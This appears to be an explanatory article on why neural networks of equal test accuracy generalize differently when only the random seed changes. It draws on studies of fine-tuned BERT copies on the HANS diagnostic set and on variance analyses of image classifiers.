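# Why equally accurate neural networks generalize differently when only the random seed changes

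## What does it mean for equally accurate networks to generalize differently?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, and part of this process depends on chance. Training the same network twice on the same examples with identical settings therefore produces different weights unless the random choices are also the same. The two networks usually score about the same on a standard test, but they can give very different answers on inputs unlike the training examples. This matters because the standard test is often the only evidence people have when they decide that a network is good enough to use.

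### Training and its chance elements

Training needs a measure of error. This measure, the loss, is a single number that is low when the network's outputs match the right answers. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right category: about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. The training loss is the average over all *N* examples,

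L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together and ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Because *N* is huge, the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch *B* of examples:

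θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/|B|) Σᵢ∈B ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t)).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes several.

Think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. For a linear model the landscape has a simple shape, and Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that such a model, trained with the usual classification loss and a suitable learning rate schedule, always ends at the lowest point. Networks with several layers have no such guarantee. Their landscape is not a single bowl and the number of training steps is finite, so training may stop somewhere other than the global minimum (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Where a network ends up depends on its starting point and its path,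 and chance affects both.

Computers take their "random" numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a fixed series. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. It also controls dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, and, in image training, random crops and flips. A run is one complete training with one seed. A population of runs is a set of many runs that differ only in what the experimenter varies on purpose. Nobody can tell from a seed's value what kind of network it will produce.

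A language model is first pretrained to predict words in a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the size of one such model as 405 billion weights and similar parameters, and its training text as over 15 trillion words or word-parts. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a narrower task with a much smaller set of examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic recipe for BERT, a language model from 2018. The experimenter starts from the pretrained weights and adds one new output layer with random initial weights. In the paper's version of BERT, that layer held 2,048 of 340 million weights, or 0.0006%. Every fine-tuning run therefore starts from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changes only the initial values of the new layer, the order of the examples, and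 the pattern of dropout.

Small changes of this kind are enough to produce a different network. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of chance, holding the others fixed. The classifier sorted pictures into ten categories with about 90% accuracy. Whichever source or combination they varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, yet any two runs disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of the test pictures. That is about half the possible maximum, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20%.

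To find the smallest disturbance with the same effect, they then changed one weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three epochs the altered network was more than ten points more accurate than the original (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training the two were nearly equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but across many such runs the variation was roughly as large as from any other source. Any change in the weights, however slight, grows during training, which explains why it made so little difference which source they varied.

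Even with a fixed seed, training can give different results. Computers round the numbers they store, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Graphics processors, which do most training, add numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one execution to the next. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, reordered sums of a million random numbers and got totals that differed by a few parts in a quadrillion. Training can magnify differences this small. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, results may differ between kinds of processor even with identical seeds. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that networks trained on different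 models of graphics processor can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. Experimenters can force the software to use a fixed order, though this usually slows training. If they do not, part of the variation they attribute to the seed comes from the hardware.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network generalizes when it gives right answers on inputs that were not in its training set. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes between new inputs that come from the same source as the training data, called in-distribution (ID), and those that come from a different source, called out-of-distribution (OOD). A standard test set in language processing is generated in the same way as the training set, so a high score shows only that the network does well on ID inputs. In studies of random seeds, "equally accurate" nearly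 always means equal ID accuracy.

OOD covers many kinds of input, so researchers learn little from a low score on an arbitrary strange one. They learn more from a diagnostic set, which is a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a network must judge whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, which works well on ordinary examples. Their diagnostic set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence contains every word of the second but the answer is no.

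The word-overlap shortcut is an example of a rule, a procedure that describes a network's answers across inputs. A heuristic is a rule that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. Both terms describe only the network's answers. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces those answers.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a network must label strings of parentheses true or false, and its training set contains only two kinds of string. In those labelled true, the parentheses are properly nested, as in "(())". In those labelled false, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ, as in "((()". At least two rules fit every label, since a network could check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal or whether the parentheses are properly nested.

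Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. The equal-numbers rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule requires this too, and also that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position *j*, so that each closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match. In "())(", the difference o(j) − c(j) takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0. The string satisfies the equal-numbers rule because the difference ends at zero, but it breaks the nesting rule because the difference is negative at the third symbol.

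| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | yes |
|() | true | true | yes |
| ((() | false | false | yes |
|)( | true | false | no |

Two networks could therefore label every training string correctly, score 100% on any ID test, and give opposite answers to "())(". The training set is ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules give identical answers on all of it. Of the 184,756 strings of length 20 with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, only 16,796 are properly nested. The training set leaves out the rest, which are the strings that separate the rules and outnumber the nested ones ten to one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on such a set and used the separating strings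 as their OOD test.

Which of the two rules is the heuristic depends on what the classifier's builder wanted. If the aim was to check nesting, then counting is the shortcut, and a network that counts scores 0% on the separating strings. The training labels don't show which rule was intended. Natural data are rarely this ambiguous. The data that McCoy and colleagues used for ordinary testing do contain sentence pairs that share most of their words and for which the answer is no. But there are so few of these pairs that a network can ignore them and lose little accuracy, so the pressure against the shortcut is weak.

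This situation is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a machine-learning pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 rules out most pairs of numbers but still has many solutions. They treat underspecification as a separate problem from a mismatch between training and use, and report it in fields from medical imaging to genomics. If the training labels followed the wrong rule, one would expect every run to learn that rule and fail in the same way, whereas runs of an underspecified pipeline can generalize differently.

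More data would help only up to a point. Many strings like "())(" labeled false would rule out counting, but some other rule would still agree with nesting on everything in the enlarged set and differ outside it. The definition also covers only which outcomes a pipeline can produce, not how often it produces each one. If a pipeline yields nesting in 999 runs out of 1,000 and counting in one, both outcomes are possible, but the seed hardly matters for most purposes. If the split is 60 to 40, the user learns very little from an ID test about which kind of network they have.

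### Behaviour, rules and mechanisms

Writing on this subject often switches between three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that runs differ in OOD behaviour. Supporting it requires a population of runs with nearly equal ID accuracy, one OOD test for all of them, and score differences larger than chance would produce on a limited test set. These differences don't establish their cause, since two runs might both rely on the same shortcut, one more consistently than the other.

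A spread of scores is not enough to show that runs follow different rules. A score of 55% on the separating strings could come from a network that is close to guessing, or from one that answers true exactly when the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Li and colleagues found networks that answered the separating strings in this second way. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter can check whether the individual answers match the proposed rule's predictions on each string, including fresh strings. The case is stronger if the runs fall into groups whose members give nearly the same answers, with few runs in between. Even then, the evidence only favours one rule over the alternatives the experimenter thought to check, because any finite list of answers fits many rules.

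Two networks that give different answers to the same input must differ somewhere in their internal computations, but networks can also give the same answers through different mechanisms. For example, one way to test whether a string of parentheses is properly nested is to keep a running count of opening minus closing parentheses from left to right, and reject the string if the count ever falls below zero or ends above it. Another is to repeatedly delete every adjacent "()" and accept the string if nothing remains. The two procedures agree on every string, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the network, typically from ablation, in which the experimenter disables or overwrites a part and records how the answers change. However, ablation on familiar inputs can miss what a part does on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues flattened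 a component of their networks called attention, ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average while OOD answers changed substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated.

The central question is whether training yields a predictable distribution over rules or mechanisms. Suppose that 100 runs on the parentheses task split into 60 that count and 40 that check nesting. Even if the next run is as unpredictable as a single coin toss, another 100 runs with new seeds might split in about the same way, and it may be possible to work out the split beforehand from the architecture, the training data and the settings.

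## How differently do language models behave when only the fine-tuning seed changes?

The training set of the parentheses task leaves out every string that could separate the two rules, so it isn't surprising that runs differ on those strings. Earlier experiments had found large differences between runs, but on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the seed matters as much when the training data are ordinary English sentences. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds and compared them on familiar and unfamiliar sentences. They posted the results in 2019 and published them at a workshop in November 2020. BERT dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current language models, so the results may not apply to them.

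### The task and its training data

In natural language inference, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The network should answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The premise that someone lives in Carrollton is neutral toward the hypothesis that they have a house there, because they may or may not have one.

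The copies learned the task from MNLI, a dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its original sentences come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each one, a paid crowd worker wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs and draws on five of the ten kinds. Four more workers labeled each test pair, and the majority label counted as the right answer. Individual labels matched it 88.7% of the time, so even careful people would not score 100%.

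This way of collecting data favours an overlap shortcut, which is to answer entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Reusing the words of the original is a quick way to write a sentence that must be true, and Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers did this to save effort. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training pairs with complete overlap where the answer is entailment, and only 261 where it is something else. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could get these right with a second shortcut about negation and still ignore word order. That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of nearly 393,000, that clearly contradict the overlap shortcut.

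### Three heuristics and a test that exposes them

The same paper introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three heuristics that each lead a network to answer "entailment" too readily.

- The lexical overlap heuristic is the word-overlap shortcut from the previous section. It wrongly accepts "The lawyer visited the doctors" after "The doctors visited the lawyer".
- The subsequence heuristic accepts a hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It wrongly accepts "The lawyer danced" after "The senator near the lawyer danced".
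- The constituent heuristic accepts a hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It wrongly accepts "The actor slept" after "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

Every complete unit is an unbroken stretch, and every unbroken stretch consists of words from the premise. A network that always follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail on all three kinds of pair. To keep the kinds distinct, HANS includes no lexical overlap pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

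HANS has 30 subcategories, ten for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the other five. A template generates 1,000 pairs for each subcategory, 30,000 in all. Any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly go with any verb, so a network can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the experimenters counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment.

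People can do the test. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97% on a sample, and crowd workers scored 76%. The crowd workers were about as accurate on pairs whose right answer was entailment (75%) as on the others (77%), so their errors don't seem to come from an overlap shortcut.

### A hundred copies on familiar sentences

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs with the standard procedure, updating all the weights in both the pretrained model and the new output layer. Between runs, they varied only the output layer's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

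The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which comes from the same sources as the training set and served as the in-distribution test. They also tended to be right and wrong about the same pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly, which together make up 72% of the set. Only 8 pairs split the copies exactly in half. Some of the 526 shared errors probably reflect faulty labels. In one, the hypothesis is labelled as entailed but attributes a figure to a report that the premise never mentions. Other errors are on pairs that require counting or everyday knowledge, such as the length of a forearm.

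On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. At this accuracy they could disagree on at most 32%, so the observed 6.9% is about a fifth of the maximum. For the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, disagreement was about half of the maximum. The shared pretrained weights are a likely reason for the closer agreement, though neither experiment tests this. These results alone would suggest that the seed hardly matters for BERT.

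### The same copies on HANS

The 100 copies differed in accuracy on the pairs where a heuristic gives the wrong answer. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with the five lexical overlap subcategories listed separately.

| Test items | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| Misleading lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
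| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Misleading constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Anyone who knows English can see that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, one copy got none right and another got two thirds right, although their MNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 points.

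Most of the numbers in the table are below 50%, which is what a coin toss would score. This can seem odd, since a network that had learned nothing should do as well as a coin. The reason is that every misleading pair has the same right answer, non-entailment. Accuracy on these pairs is therefore

accuracy = 1 − (share of pairs on which the network answers "entailment").

A network that always follows the heuristic always answers "entailment" and scores 0% on the misleading pairs. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of a systematic wrong rule, since guessing would give a score near the middle. Treating 50% as chance is a convention. A network that chose evenly among its original three labels would score 67% on those pairs, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment, and 33% on the rest.

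The copies varied little on most of HANS, which summaries of the experiment usually leave out when they quote the range from 0 to 66%. The standard deviation exceeded 10 points in only 5 of the 30 subcategories. Four of these are in the table. The fifth consists of pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where scores ranged from 14 to 70%. Mean accuracy was at least 96% in 14 of the 15 subcategories where the heuristics give the right answer. It was 17% or lower in the ten remaining subcategories where they give the wrong answer. Passives are the clearest example, since no copy could reliably tell that "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". Consistency across seeds is no evidence of competence here, because all the runs may share the same mistake.

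The best copies were also not very good. The top score on misleading lexical overlap was 55%, and the highest scores in the four subcategories that varied most were between 66 and 76%. The copies therefore don't divide into some that learned English grammar and others that missed it. Still, a copy that scored 55% was not guessing at random, because random guessing would also score about 50% on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and every copy scored at least 93% on those in the lexical overlap group. So the best copies could partly tell valid pairs from invalid ones, while the worst answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

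The published figures also give a hint about what differs between the copies. The lexical overlap score is the average of five subcategories of equal size. If the five scores had varied independently of one another, the standard deviation of their average would have been

√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6 points.

If the copies' accuracies on the five sentence types had been perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their average would have been (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1) / 5 = 13 points. It was 12, so a copy that did comparatively well on swapped subjects and objects tended to do well on relative clauses and prepositional phrases too. This fits the idea that the copies differ mainly in how strongly they rely on word overlap, and much less in separate grammatical skills. The averages can't show whether that reliance varies smoothly or whether the copies fall into distinct groups.

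### Other runs and other models

In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned only one BERT on MNLI and reported accuracies of 0% on swapped subjects and objects, 25% on prepositional phrases, 18% on relative clauses, 39% on conjunctions and 0% on passives. The average is 16%, one standard deviation below the mean of the later 100 copies. They took the 0% on swaps as a sign that training on MNLI had failed to connect BERT's knowledge of subjects and objects to the inference task. Their general point held up, but the 0% was partly due to the seed, and another run might have given 50 or 60%.

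At about the same time, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested more models with fewer seeds each in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, and found that the instability was not limited to one version of BERT. They trained each model with ten seeds. The models included BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which is much like BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Scores on MNLI were steady for all of them. After adjusting for test set size, the standard deviation on HANS was between 6.6 and 18.5 times that on MNLI for the six versions of these models, partly because HANS sentences are so alike that a network tends to get them right or wrong together.

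ESIM, an older network without pretraining, is an exception. Its ratio was 0.82, so its HANS scores were as steady as its MNLI scores. In the HANS paper, ESIM had scored close to zero on almost every misleading subcategory and close to 100% on the others, which left little room for its scores to vary. The BERT copies showed the same pattern on passives.

Zhou and colleagues found a gap of only about 4 points between the best and worst overall HANS scores, against the 50-point gap on misleading lexical overlap pairs in the table. The two results are compatible because those pairs make up one sixth of HANS, so a 50-point gap on them moves the overall score by about 8 points, and ten runs will usually miss the extremes that 100 runs reach. The overall score alone understates how much the copies differ.

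More recent fine-tuning runs show the same contrast between a steady ID score and an unsteady OOD score. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a baseline BERT, fine-tuned in the ordinary way on MNLI, scored 84.61% ± 0.19 on MNLI and 9.53% ± 9.78 on examples with misleading lexical overlap. The second average is much lower than the 28% average of the 100 copies, so the typical OOD score probably depends on details of the training set-up as well as on the seed. In *When Does Meaning Backfire* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is right for only half of them.

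### Why the copies might differ

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation arises because the loss surface has many local minima, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss, and training is about equally likely to reach any of them. The initial weights and the order of the examples could then easily determine which one a run reaches. This is plausible because counterexamples are so scarce that a network that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

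The other half of their explanation is that BERT has a weak inductive bias. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for one rule over another when both fit the data. A learner with a strong bias towards grammatical structure would learn rules that use grammar even if a word-overlap rule did almost as well in training. Without such a bias, small random differences in training have more influence on the result.

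The experiment supports only part of this account. All the copies had the same data, architecture and pretrained weights, so differences in the classifier's starting weights and the example order (and perhaps the hardware's rounding) are enough to produce very different OOD behaviour. The experiment can't show whether the starting weights or the example order matters more, since both changed in every run. McCoy and colleagues also didn't examine the loss surface. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers did so for the same 100 copies and reported that the more and less successful ones lie in separate basins.

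A competing explanation is that some copies had not settled into a minimum. Zhou and colleagues tracked accuracy during training and found that it fluctuated strongly on HANS while the MNLI curve stayed smooth. If one run's HANS score moves up and down between checkpoints, some of the difference between two finished copies may reflect when training stopped. Three epochs is a short training run, and we can't tell from the 100 final scores alone whether the copies differ for this reason or because they settled into different minima.

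### The comparison with people

McCoy and colleagues contrast the copies, which saw identical examples but generalized differently, with people, who hear very different sentences in childhood but still end up with similar grammars. They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky for the claim about people and did not test human learners themselves.

The human scores on HANS don't fill this gap. They show that adults can mostly judge such sentences, but not whether learners with different experience arrive at the same rules. The crowd workers' average of 76% is also little evidence of how much individuals differed, and it covers only the 95 participants who passed very easy control questions, after the experimenters discarded 105 others. The contrast with humans is a reasonable motivation for more consistent networks, but the evidence for that contrast comes from linguistics.

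### Two proposed remedies

One remedy is to use models with stronger inductive biases. The 100-copy experiment doesn't test this, since all the copies had the same architecture. The HANS paper offers a little indirect evidence. Of its four models, SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical tree as part of its input, did best on misleading subsequence pairs. But the paper relies on one set of scores per model, and a single run isn't enough to tell how much of a modest difference between two models is due to the seed.

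The other remedy is a training set that covers more linguistic phenomena, so that ignoring them raises a network's training error. Min and colleagues tested this, using the original 100 copies as a baseline. They swapped subject and object in MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the resulting pairs as non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each number of added pairs.

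With the largest set of added pairs, accuracy on misleading lexical overlap rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On swapped subjects and objects, the models reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405 or more. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, rising from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases, for instance. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much of the necessary grammar in pretraining, and that MNLI alone contains few examples in which grammar matters for this task. Passives were an exception, reaching only 13%, so BERT may lack the grammatical knowledge they require.

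The result on swapped subjects and objects is the most informative about seeds. The original copies scored between 0 and 66% on these pairs. Adding about 400 examples, roughly 0.1% of the training set, raised the mean to 100%, so every run scored 100% and the seed no longer affected this subcategory. This is good evidence that the variation came from a gap in the data, but only for a kind of error that the experimenters already knew about and could write examples for.

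### What a change of pretraining seed might add

Every copy began from the same pretrained BERT, so the experiment measured only the variation from fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would make the copies differ even more, but they did not test this.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested a similar idea on a much smaller scale. They pretrained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and varied only the initial weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned every network on a new task, computing the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. Each training example used four cities, all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world,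 and the OOD test mixed the two groups. OOD accuracy ranged from 7 to 50%, while the median network scored 89% on the ID test.

To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each with different example orders. For networks that generalized clearly well or clearly badly, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed had. Only borderline networks changed noticeably between fine-tuning runs. This agrees with the conjecture, but the networks had six layers and learned an invented geometry, so we can't tell from this result how much a new pretraining seed would have widened the range for BERT on HANS.

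## How can a real difference between runs be told from chance?

A run's score is its accuracy on a finite set of test items, and it can vary between seeds for two reasons. One network may be more accurate on the whole distribution the items came from, in which case it would also do better on fresh items. Or two networks may be equally accurate on that distribution but err on different items, and one happens to make fewer errors on this test. Only the first kind of difference matters to someone who will use the network on new inputs, because luck on one test set doesn't carry over to another.

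Chance differences between runs are easy to mistake for real ones. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that researchers often treat as a publishable improvement. But the gap is large mainly because there were so many runs. The standard deviation was only 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve usually span between seven and eight standard deviations, or about 1.8 points here. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but scores on a single test set can't establish that.

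### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

A direct check is to test every run on two separate sets of items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, did this with CIFAR-10, using 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths and splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the full test set, and the best exceeded 95%. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second half, and the single best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

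After only four epochs of training, by contrast, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so those networks did differ in quality.

### Separating scatter from quality

Jordan also showed how to measure the two sources of variation with only one test set. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get item *i* wrong. Suppose that errors are independent, meaning that a run's error on one item doesn't change its chance of an error on any other. Each item then acts like a biased coin, and a run's error rate on *n* items is the average of *n* coin tosses. Its variance across runs is

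V_ind = (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This assumption is surprisingly accurate for long CIFAR-10 training. For example, 36.2% of the runs labelled one picture correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. After 64 epochs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. After four epochs, it gives 0.22, but he observed 0.56.

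The excess over the formula measures the real differences. The variance of an average contains a term for each item and a covariance term for each pair of items. If some runs are better than others, a run that gets one item right is more likely to get another right as well, so the covariances are positive on average. Jordan proves that the covariance between two randomly drawn items is, on average, exactly the variance of the runs' true error rates. An unbiased estimate of this distribution-wise variance is therefore

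σ² = n/(n − 1) · [Var(test error) − V_ind].

The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. The last column divides the distribution-wise variance by the variance of the test scores.

| Training and test set | Test scores | Distribution-wise | Genuine share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
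| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On both image sets, fully trained networks perform almost equally well on the distribution they were trained for.

The last two rows come from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-large is less stable, and its test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Dodge and colleagues had raised BERT-large's validation scores by repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the best run. Jordan's analysis supports this approach for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it would mostly select lucky runs. The BERT-large runs also show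 that some differences between seeds appear on ID data, where an ordinary test can find them.

### Why the errors scatter

Equally good networks can still have different test scores, and Jordan traces the size of this variation to class-wise calibration. This means, for example, that of all the pictures that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat", 30 to 40% really are cats. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that this holds approximately for trained networks.

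With two categories, the consequence is easy to derive. If a share *q* of runs label an item positive, calibration implies that a share *q* of such items really are positive. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of its correctness on one item is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If the runs are equally good overall, the variance of their scores on *n* items is therefore about

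error rate / (2n).

The accuracy of a classifier with 10% error on 10,000 test items should vary by about 0.22 points between seeds. Jordan checked the formula behind this estimate on 511 two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks in how much accuracy varied. The textbook formula, p(1 − p)/n, treats every item as equally hard, and it overestimated the variance on the ordinary ten-category task by a factor of about 2.5.

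Calibration also implies that two runs should disagree about as often as one run is wrong. This was roughly true of the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, which had about 10% error and disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of the pictures. But the 100 copies of BERT were wrong on about 16% of MNLI pairs, while two copies disagreed on only 6.9%, so they shared many of their errors.

### When the test data differ from the training data

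Jordan tested the same 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other image sets. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to match the original distribution. It was much larger on three sets designed to differ from the training data: 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, a group of 50 runs will on average contain a pair of networks whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point.

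The networks that did well on one unfamiliar set did not generally do well on the others. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were essentially unrelated. The strongest link was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, but even there one score explained only 14% of the variance in the other. A seed may therefore produce a network that is good at sketches, but there is little sign that any seed produces one that is good at unfamiliar pictures in general.

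Jordan does not claim to know why the variance grows, but connects it to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues about a simple linear classifier. Training changes such a model's weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In any other direction, the weights keep their random initial values, so the model's output for an input that points that way depends on the seed. The theory is plausible for deep networks and consistent with these results, but the ImageNet experiment does not test the mechanism.

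### The same check on HANS

The image networks differed by fractions of a point, and the differences between the BERT copies on HANS are much larger. Each HANS subcategory has 1,000 items, and on swapped subjects and objects the 100 copies averaged 19%. If their errors were independent and all items were equally hard, the standard deviation of the scores would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points. Items of unequal difficulty would make it smaller still. The observed standard deviation was 17 points, so the variance is nearly 190 times what independent errors could produce, and more than 99% of it reflects real differences between the copies.

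The correlation between items needn't be strong to have this effect. If every pair of items had the same correlation ρ, the variance would be

[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where *p* is the average accuracy. Solving for ρ gives about 0.19. With 1,000 items there are nearly half a million pairs, and a modest correlation across all of them outweighs everything that the individual items contribute. The scores of the copies vary as much as if the test had only five independent items.

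On MNLI the same formula overestimates the variation. With 9,815 items and 84% accuracy, it gives a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 9815), or 0.37 points. The 100 copies all scored within 1.2 points of one another, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 points. The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that each copy has an 84% chance of getting every item right. On 72% of the items, all 100 copies were right or all were wrong, and those items add nothing to the variation.

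The disagreement rate gives a better figure. If exactly one of two copies is right, they must have chosen different labels, so the average chance of this is at most the disagreement rate, 6.9%. For an item that a share *p* of copies get right, this chance is 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) is therefore at most 3.45%, far below the 13.4% that the simple formula assumes. Independent errors would then give a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. The remaining variation suggests that the copies also differ slightly in quality on MNLI, by perhaps 0.15 points.

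### Correlated errors and what they mean

Zhou and colleagues split the variance the same way three years before Jordan, using ten runs per model. They report the square roots of the two parts, so all the BERT-base figures in this table are in percentage points.

| Test set | Total | From items separately | From covariance between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
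| HANS, all items | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning, Stress Test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
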